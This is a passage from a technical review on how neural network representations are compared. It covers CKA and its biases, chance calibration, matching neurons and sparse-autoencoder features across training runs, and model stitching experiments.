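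Ding and colleagues proposed returning to the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure of how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation. They compared it with CKA and PWCCA on 30,480 examples, checking whether the pairs that a measure placed far apart also differed most in behaviour. When the layers came from different depths, CKA tracked probe accuracy best, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks. When they deleted components, the correlations were 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. Procrustes was close to the best in both cases.

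Their results also weaken the common assumption that networks differing only in their seeds should have similar representations. They used 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds. The models performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on sentences where a simple word-matching shortcut fails. All three measures partly tracked this variation, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.57, so some of the difference they find between seeds reflects a real difference in behaviour. When the pretraining seed varied too, no measure's correlation with accuracy on unusual sentences exceeded 0.25.

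Strong directions dominate Procrustes scores too, though less than they dominate CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) includes a proof that CKA depends on the square of a changed component's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. For networks C and E, that related score is a²/(a² + 1), which is 0.80 when a is 2 and 0.99 when a is 10. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes deleting components in the reverse order, largest first, from an artificial representation whose variances fall off gradually. Removing only the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27 and the Procrustes score from 1 to 0.39.

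### A few inputs can decide the score

A few extreme inputs can also dominate a score, because even one can create a high-variance direction. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that such inputs explain the block structure, a long run of nearly identical layers they had seen in large image classifiers. Most test images had small values along the first principal component of those layers, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median.

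In one 164-layer network, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, while in a second network with the same architecture but a different seed, they had white ones. A plain blue picture activated the first network's middle layers much more strongly than a plain white one did, and the second network showed the reverse. When the researchers excluded the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the comparison, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, excluding 1 per cent was enough.

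As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two networks' first components. The blocks of different seeds looked so unlike each other because their first components came from different image backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues also tried kernels other than the dot product. All were sensitive to the dominant images, though the dot product produced the strongest blocks.

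Changing how networks are trained can help, as can changing how similarity is measured. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the block structure, and penalising the first principal component removed it without hurting accuracy on new images.

### Scores and behaviour can come apart

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move together. Split the inputs into two groups, copy the representation, and in the copy shift one whole group a distance c in any direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

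ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's average vector before the shift, and x runs over all the centred vectors. The participation ratio, D = (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. The λs are the variances of the principal components.

Network C is an example of this, because stretching network A's dog-or-car neuron moves the two cars away from the two dogs. In A, ρ is 1/2, m is (1, 0), the average squared length is 2 and D is 2, so the limit is 1 × 1/2 × √2 ≈ 0.71, matching the earlier calculation. The limit is much lower when only one input moves. With 10,000 inputs and ten effective dimensions, moving one point of average length gives a limit of about 0.0003, although the other 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another.

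When some of the points in a representation shift in one direction, a later layer can easily be unaffected, because its weights only need to be perpendicular to that direction. Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a small image classifier. In the last layer before the output, they found the boundaries that best separated the ten classes and moved some of the points in a direction that crossed none of them. The CKA similarity score between the original and shifted versions fell quickly to 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

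They then trained a finished classifier further, to keep its original outputs while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen pattern. Its accuracy on test images fell from 85.9 per cent to between 85.4 and 85.5 per cent, whether the training pushed all of its layers towards high linear CKA with one another or towards low CKA. They also produced heatmaps of the scores in the shapes of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, at similar accuracy. In one of the altered networks, the extra training had moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest, which is the change their formula describes.

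CKA can also stay high when networks have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared three classifiers, one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one untrained. Their early layers had fairly high CKA scores, but the image filters in those layers looked drastically different, and the layers differed in usefulness when tested with linear probes. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports the opposite case, in which connectors between two networks perform well even though CKA drops significantly.

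Deliberate manipulation does not show that ordinary training distorts scores this much. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may never occur in many applications, and they worry most about comparing models whose training history is unknown. But the dominant images in the block structure arose without deliberate manipulation, and researchers sometimes train directly on a similarity score. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations from different subjects, added a reward for CKA between subjects during training. This raised CKA on the training batches, but agreement on held-out data, measured with RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

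Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and stating which notion of similarity each one captures. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed the few studies that compare similarity scores with behaviour and found that no single measure consistently performed best.

### Wide layers score high by chance

Linear CKA can be well above zero for two layers with nothing in common. Suppose two layers of d neurons respond to n inputs with independent random numbers. The expected value of ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd², and ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖² are each about nd(n + d). The score is therefore about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when each layer has as many neurons as there are inputs and 0.89 when each has eight times as many.

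Two networks of random neurons can get a high similarity score because their tables of dot products match. With d neurons, the dot product of an input with itself is about d, while its dot product with another input is only about √d in size. When d is large, both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. They match only because each input resembles itself, which is true in any network.

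Similarity scores can be inflated even when two representations are genuinely similar. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two layers each mix a shared random signal with private noise, their CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. If signal and noise contribute equally, the CKA over infinitely many inputs is 0.25. The table gives the approximate score in a finite sample, with neighbour overlap computed for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

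| Neurons per input (d/n) | Linear CKA, unrelated layers | Linear CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbour overlap, unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

With eight neurons per input, a real relationship raises the score by only 0.03 over no relationship. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not grow with width, because it is the probability, k/(n − 1), that a neighbour in one network is also a neighbour in an unrelated one.

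These conditions are common in practice. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input. Trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do, and the effective number of dimensions D then replaces d in the formula. So d/(n + d) is close to the worst case for a layer of a given width.

The problem is often severe in brain research, because recordings often include far more measurements per photograph than there are photographs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They also shuffled the recordings so that each photograph was paired with the brain response to a different one. For functional MRI, which tracks blood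 flow, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one. For magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, the two scores were equal.

Debiased CKA corrects this by leaving out the comparisons of inputs with themselves. It sets the diagonals of both tables K and L to zero, giving K̊ and L̊, and replaces the sum of products in CKA's numerator with

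[sum(K̊ ∘ L̊) + sum(K̊) · sum(L̊) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · sum(K̊L̊) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, K̊L̊ is the ordinary matrix product, and "sum" adds up all of a table's entries. The second and third terms do the centring without bringing the diagonal back. The same formula replaces both parts of the denominator. The corrected score can range from −1 to 1, and for unrelated layers it stays near 0. In the tests by Murphy and colleagues, it was zero for random and shuffled data. With the correct pairing, there was a small positive similarity for functional MRI and none for magnetoencephalography, so most of the similarity measured with ordinary CKA was not a response to the photographs.

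Debiasing CKA does not correct for dominant directions. In the artificial example from *Geometric Stability*, deleting the largest component lowered debiased CKA to 0.26 and ordinary CKA to 0.27.

### When the neurons are also a sample

Debiased CKA assumes that the researcher has data from every neuron of interest. This is true of a layer in an artificial network, but an electrode array records only a few of the neurons in a brain region. Xiong and colleagues use a simple case to prove that no formula can estimate CKA correctly on average from such a sample.

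Imagine two response patterns, φ₁ and φ₂, that are uncorrelated and equally strong. Every neuron in the first system follows φ₁. In the second system, a neuron follows φ₁ with probability p and φ₂ otherwise. The true CKA between the systems is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

An experimenter who records N neurons from the second system learns about p only from how many of them follow φ₁. That count is binomial, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over any range of p. For the same reason, the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator.

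The squared centered kernel distance avoids the problem because it has no denominator:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here K and L are the centred kernels of the complete systems, and the products are averaged over pairs of inputs. Each term can be estimated without bias by skipping every comparison of an input with itself and, in the first two terms, of a neuron with itself. Xiong and colleagues found that the estimates improve fastest when the numbers of inputs and neurons increase together. They do not claim that the distance is a better measure in general.

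Treating neurons as a sample also changes how to interpret a chance score. Two independent sets of random activations, with as many neurons as inputs, have a CKA of 0.5. If these neurons are the whole of each network, the networks are unrelated and 0.5 is too high. But if they are small samples from two much larger systems in which every input resembles only itself, the two systems have identical kernels, so the true CKA is 1 and 0.5 is too low. A researcher therefore has to decide which case applies before correcting the score.

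### Searching many layers for the best match

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated networks exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ measures how much the chance scores vary. The bound holds even when neighbouring layers are correlated, as they are in real networks.

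The growth is slow, but it always favours deeper networks. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, and both properties can raise their raw scores regardless of what the models have learned.

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with a permutation test, which compares the observed score with the scores that the same data give when the inputs no longer correspond. For a single pair of layers it works as follows:

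1. Compute the observed score s between X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that, for example, each photograph goes with a randomly chosen caption. Compute the score again. This breaks any relationship between the networks but keeps each one's width, scale and distribution of activations.
3. Repeat the shuffling K times, with K at least 200.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the observed one, and take the threshold τ at the 95th percentile. With K = 200, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
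5. Calculate the p-value, which is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, plus one, divided by K + 1.
6. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

If the networks are unrelated, the true pairing of inputs is just another random pairing, so its similarity score has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any similarity measure and any distribution of activations.

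For the two layers in the table with a true CKA of 0.25, rescaling recovers that value from different raw scores. With one neuron per input, the raw score is about 0.625 and the chance level is about 0.5, so the rescaled score is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. With eight neurons per input, the raw score is 0.917 and the chance level is 0.889, which again gives 0.25. In practice, the threshold is slightly higher than the average chance score, so the calibrated value is slightly lower.

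In step 2 of a search over many layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all pairs, and keeps only the highest. These K highest scores, one from each shuffle, replace the shuffled scores in the remaining steps, so the threshold accounts for the advantage of searching many pairs. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the best of many calibrated scores still rises with the number of pairs.

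Gröger and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, drawn from a normal distribution and from distributions with more extreme values. Raw scores for unrelated data rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The method found a false similarity in at most 5 per cent of cases, and it detected a planted signal more often as the signal grew stronger. When they searched 2 to 128 layers of unrelated networks for the highest score, the raw maximum rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two corrections work differently.

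They also tested real image models on 1,024 pictures. With the number of pictures fixed, the chance threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Using the same method, they found that agreement about neighbours holds up better than agreement measured by CKA.

Calibration by shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which fails if the data contain clusters, such as many frames from one video. A valid test must then shuffle within the clusters or move whole clusters together. A low p-value only rules out there being no relationship at all, which is a weak claim about two networks that have both learned something about the same pictures. Xiong and colleagues add that shuffling does not correct for having recorded only some of a system's neurons. Calibration also does not correct for dominant directions, so networks that respond like C and E to thousands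 of photographs would still have a calibrated CKA close to 1.

### A checklist for reading a reported score

1. Find the number of inputs n and the width d. For ordinary linear CKA, compare the score with d/(n + d), and for neighbour overlap with k/(n − 1).
2. Look for a control with shuffled inputs, or a debiased score. If the study sampled neurons as well as inputs, neither is enough.
3. Check whether the score comes from one pair of layers chosen in advance or from the best of many. If it is the best of many, the chance baseline should come from the same search.
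4. Check how much of the variance the first principal component carries, and whether the score survives without that component or without the most extreme 1 per cent of inputs.
5. Look for a second measure that ignores different things, such as Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap alongside CKA.
6. Compare the score with the one for two networks that differ only in their seeds.
7. Ask whether anyone trained the networks to raise the score, and whether the study also tested behaviour, especially on unusual inputs.

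## Matching individual neurons and features across networks

Scores such as CKA and CCA compare whole layers, so two networks can score high without having any neuron in common. Networks A and B from the worked example have a CKA of 1, yet no neuron in A has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any neuron in B, because each of B's neurons mixes A's two features. Researchers who want to explain a network part by part need to know whether separate training runs learn the same parts, because an explanation of one network carries over to another only if they do.

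### Three ways to pair neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained one image classifier four times on ImageNet, each time from different random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. Their first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. The researchers recorded each unit's activations over the whole validation set and correlated them with those of every unit in the same layer of another network.

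Li and colleagues paired the units of two networks in two ways. The first method matches each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most, even if that unit already has a partner. The second uses each unit only once and finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. The two methods chose the same partner for most units. Where they differed, the partner from the one-to-one method was often much less correlated. The researchers suggest this happens because the networks can use different numbers of units for the same feature. For example, if one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, one of the six must be paired with an almost unrelated filter.

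The best first-layer pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well:

| Layer | Units | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Error of a linear mapping, no penalty | Error with a penalty strength of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.48 | 0.44 |

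The last two columns come from the one-to-many method, in which Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to zero. If a unit in one network corresponds to a small group in the other, setting most weights to zero should reduce accuracy only slightly. This held in the first two layers up to a penalty strength of 0.001, but a strength of 0.01 raised the error to about 0.5. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a first-layer unit with an error of 0.235, and 2.5 units were enough in the second layer. In layers 3 to 5, the mapping predicted little even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this, and they said a better-trained mapping might have done better.

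The many-to-many method groups units from both networks at once. The researchers built a graph from all the correlations between units, within and between the two networks, so that strongly correlated units were neighbours. They then split the units into clusters using spectral clustering, which uses the graph's main eigenvectors to find groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. In one cluster, four units from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one network.

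Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some runs. Small groups of units in different networks often cover the same subspace, meaning the same set of possible weighted sums, but the individual units correspond to different directions within it.

### Matching subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found these methods too improvised and replaced them with a single definition. A set of neurons X in one network matches a set Y in the other if weighted sums of Y's activations can reproduce the activations of every neuron in X, and vice versa, with an error of at most a fraction ε of the length of that neuron's activation vector. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any that the other network's remaining neurons can't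 reproduce, until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

A match is "simple" if no combination of smaller matches can produce it. Networks A and B have one simple match, with two neurons on each side, because each of A's neurons can be matched only by using both of B's. Two networks would correspond neuron by neuron if they had many one-to-one simple matches, but only as wholes if they had a few large ones.

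Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, using two families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest match was very small for most convolutional layers and almost empty in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes had larger matches, which they attribute to the shared images at the input and the shared correct answers at the output. Even in those layers, they found very few small simple matches.

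This result is less encouraging than the 83 per cent of first-layer units for which Li and colleagues found a partner, but it comes from a much stricter test. If two neurons have a correlation r, the best linear prediction of one from the other has an error of √(1 − r²) times the length of the predicted neuron's activation vector, after subtracting the averages. A correlation of 0.5 passes the earlier test but still leaves a relative error of 0.87.

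The removal procedure also does not count partial overlap. For example, network A has neurons f₁ and f₂, and a new network F has neurons f₁ + f₂ and f₂ + f₃, where f₃ is the feature uncorrelated with the other two. Both networks contain f₁ + f₂ exactly, and their mean CCA is 0.79. But F can reproduce f₁ and f₂ only with an error of about 0.58 of each neuron's length. At any stricter tolerance, both of A's neurons are removed, which leaves F's neurons nothing to match, so the score is 0. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. Since CKA later matched corresponding layers of separately trained image classifiers almost every time, subspace matching probably accounts for at least part of their result.

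### Do the neuron axes matter?

If a network worked equally well after any rotation of its neurons, there would be no reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues had already found that randomly rotating one layer hurt performance, and that retraining the later layers did not fully restore it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated one layer after another in an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, each time freezing the rotated layers and retraining the rest. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. The network's performance therefore depends on the directions of its individual neurons, a property researchers call having a privileged basis.

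Yet separate training runs did not converge to the same basis. Brown and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to maximize their total covariance with another's. This maximum stayed nearly constant as they widened a 20-layer ResNet by up to 32 times. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

Studies including *Git Re-Basin* reordered one network's neurons to match another's, then averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks the average worked almost as well as either original, which suggested that the networks were nearly reorderings of each other. Brown and colleagues later found that averaging also works better as networks get wider without any reordering, even when one of the two networks is random. They conclude that wide networks tolerate noise better, so successful averaging overstates how well the neurons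 match.

Agreement rose sharply when a second network reused the first two blocks of layers from an earlier one, kept them frozen, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. This held for a convolutional network and for a Transformer that classifies images. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to begin in the first few layers, although networks that share early layers are not fully independent.

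### The universality hypothesis, 2020 to 2024

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues turned the hope that networks share parts into an explicit hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020). They made three claims, which they presented as speculative. The first is that features, which are directions in activation space that stand for properties of the input, are the basic units of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, now known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. If universality were true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it when studying a new model.

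The early support came mostly from vision. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) compared an image generator with several other vision models on 1,600 generated images. They called two units "best buddies" if each was among the other's five nearest units, and called a generator unit a Rosetta neuron if it had a best buddy in every other model. These units responded to things such as edges and faces, and the researchers used them to find generator settings that recreated sketches and cartoons. Any two networks have some best buddies, since the closest pair overall always qualifies, so the stronger evidence is that the same unit had best buddies in every model and that these responded to recognisable things.

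*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presented examples of Rosetta neurons across language models from separate developers, including Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B. These examples show that shared neurons exist in larger models, but not what fraction of all neurons they make up.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the share of neurons that recur across models. To favour agreement, they compared five language models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, using 100 million tokens (words and word fragments). A search among 98,304 candidates will find a fairly high correlation by chance, so they ran the same search over random mixtures of each layer's neurons and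 subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or just over 1 per cent, passed the threshold for matching across networks, compared with 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues point out that there is no principled threshold, but the networks are far from sharing a common set of neurons. They took this as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

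The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were inactive on most inputs but occasionally fired very strongly. Many responded to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter. Others responded to position in the text, medical writing or places in Japan. In the later layers, almost all raised or lowered the probability of a group of related next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

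*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off significantly increased prediction error, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for the low share is that neurons mix several concepts, and each run mixes them differently. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued against using neurons as units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern over many neurons.

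A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pull these mixtures apart. Given a vector h of D activations from a fixed layer, it computes a much longer vector z and then uses z to rebuild h. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Here f and g are simple functions applied to the results, and W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned weights and constants. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while letting only a few entries of z be active at once. This limit can be enforced with an L1 penalty on z or a TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in the original layer. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or change its value and observe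 how the model behaves.

Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from autoencoders trained on different language models by how strongly their activations correlated. They then compared the arrangement of the paired features using measures such as SVCCA and found significant similarity. The models appeared to share many concepts that comparing neurons had not revealed.

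Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. They trained both on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

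In the Pythia experiment, only 42 per cent of the autoencoder features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model. When the Pythia experiment was extended to nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The algorithm paired it with a feature that responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Each autoencoder therefore seems to miss interpretable features that another learns.

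Agreement fell as the autoencoders got larger and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than those with the TopK rule, and earlier studies with smaller L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported over 90 per cent agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

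### What the instability does to comparisons between models

Two autoencoders trained on the same language model share only roughly 30 to 42 per cent of their features. On these figures, autoencoders trained on two different models would share about the same proportion even if the models used exactly the same features. A low match between models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

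Close matches between features are harder to dismiss than poor ones, because random differences between autoencoders make matches rarer. But a similarity score calculated after pairing mainly describes the features that matched well. It can't show that two models have the same set of features when the set found in one model changes from one autoencoder training run to the next.

Some matches may also come from something other than the trained models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and an earlier success in matching features across the layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. The text fed to the models is another possible source. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced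 plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They named the problem after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions.

A convincing comparison between two models would need two controls. Comparing autoencoders fitted to the same model with different seeds shows the highest match one could expect, and comparing autoencoders fitted to untrained models shows how much agreement comes from the text and the method alone.

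### Are neurons mostly single-purpose after all?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, the most generous measure had rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and newer models, and says that the exact share of poles with one main job depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron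 activations in one large model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron seems to have two functions when judged by its inputs, because it fires both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the Gospel of John, but in both settings it adds the name "John" to the output.

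If this is right, researchers could compare networks neuron by neuron without training an autoencoder on each, avoiding the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. Separate runs might still learn different neurons, though. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent both come from neurons within single trained models, not from pairing the neurons of two runs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base model, so any agreement may be inherited, like the misalignment directions that fine-tuned copies of one model share.

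Networks A and B show that clean neurons can still fail to match. A's neurons separate dogs from cars and day from night. In B, the first neuron is positive only for the dog by day and negative only for the car at night, and the second does the same for the other two photographs. The positive and negative activations of every neuron are easy to describe, yet the two networks divide the photographs differently. If most neurons in modern models are this clean, the low share of matching neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would point more to runs dividing the same material differently than to runs scrambling it. Their method could test this on current models, preferably counting only the strong activations behind Cammarata's estimate.

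Differences in size also make one-to-one matching harder. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has many for specific kinds of car. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models had to keep active on each token to stay within the 2.9 per cent loss that Tigges and colleagues had allowed. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but their number rose about twentyfold.

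## Joining one network's layers to another's

Matching neurons or features shows whether separate training runs produce the same parts. Model stitching is a more practical test, in which researchers replace one network's early layers with another's and check whether the combined network still works.

### The procedure

1. Train two networks separately, then freeze them so that their weights no longer change.
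2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the front of one network, the sender, and the back of the other, the receiver.
3. Put a small connector between them, which converts the sender's activations into a form the receiver's back can take in. For image classifiers this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the activations at each position in the image.
4. Train only the connector, usually to produce the correct answers on the receiver's task.
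5. Measure the stitched network's error on new inputs and subtract the receiver's original error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

A penalty near zero means that the receiver's later layers can use what the sender's early layers produce. Geometric scores such as CKA can't test this, because they don't account for which activations the later layers depend on. Networks C and E from the worked example score almost 1 on CKA, although C's second neuron responds to f₂ and E's to f₃. If the back of C only tells dogs from cars, a connector that passes on E's first neuron gives a penalty of zero. If it instead tells day from night by the sign of f₂, no linear connector lets it classify more than three of the four photographs correctly, because no weighted sum of f₁ and f₃ has the same signs as f₂.

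A connector that is too flexible would hide this difference. Since f₂ equals f₁ times f₃, a connector that could multiply its inputs would compute f₂ from E's neurons and label all four photographs correctly, even though E's early layers had not computed f₂.

For this reason, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, allow only simple connectors, such as linear ones. As a check, they joined the front of an untrained network to the back of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially for cuts deep in the network, so the connector could not make up for the missing training. Retraining all the receiving network's later layers was a much worse test, because it could fail to distinguish a trained front from a random one.

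### The Anna Karenina scenario

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet that mislabels 43 per cent of test images. The senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each hybrid mislabelled.

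| Cut at convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a connector, the error was over 99 per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers encode images in a generic way, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

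Bansal and colleagues used stitching to decide between two extreme hypotheses about training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces representations incompatible with those of all other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

Their results supported the Anna Karenina scenario. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using several convolutional architectures and a Transformer, and could stitch each pair at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they stitched networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which used labels only to train a final linear classifier, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, CKA between corresponding layers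 ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others on partly or entirely random labels. The first half of each network's layers worked as well in a standard CIFAR-10 classifier as the classifier's own, except when the network was trained on entirely random labels.

Bansal and colleagues also found that layers from a better network could improve a weaker one. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from wider networks improved narrower ones but not the reverse. The researchers took this to mean that more data, width or training produces better versions of the same representations. All their experiments were on images.

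### Translation without a trained connector

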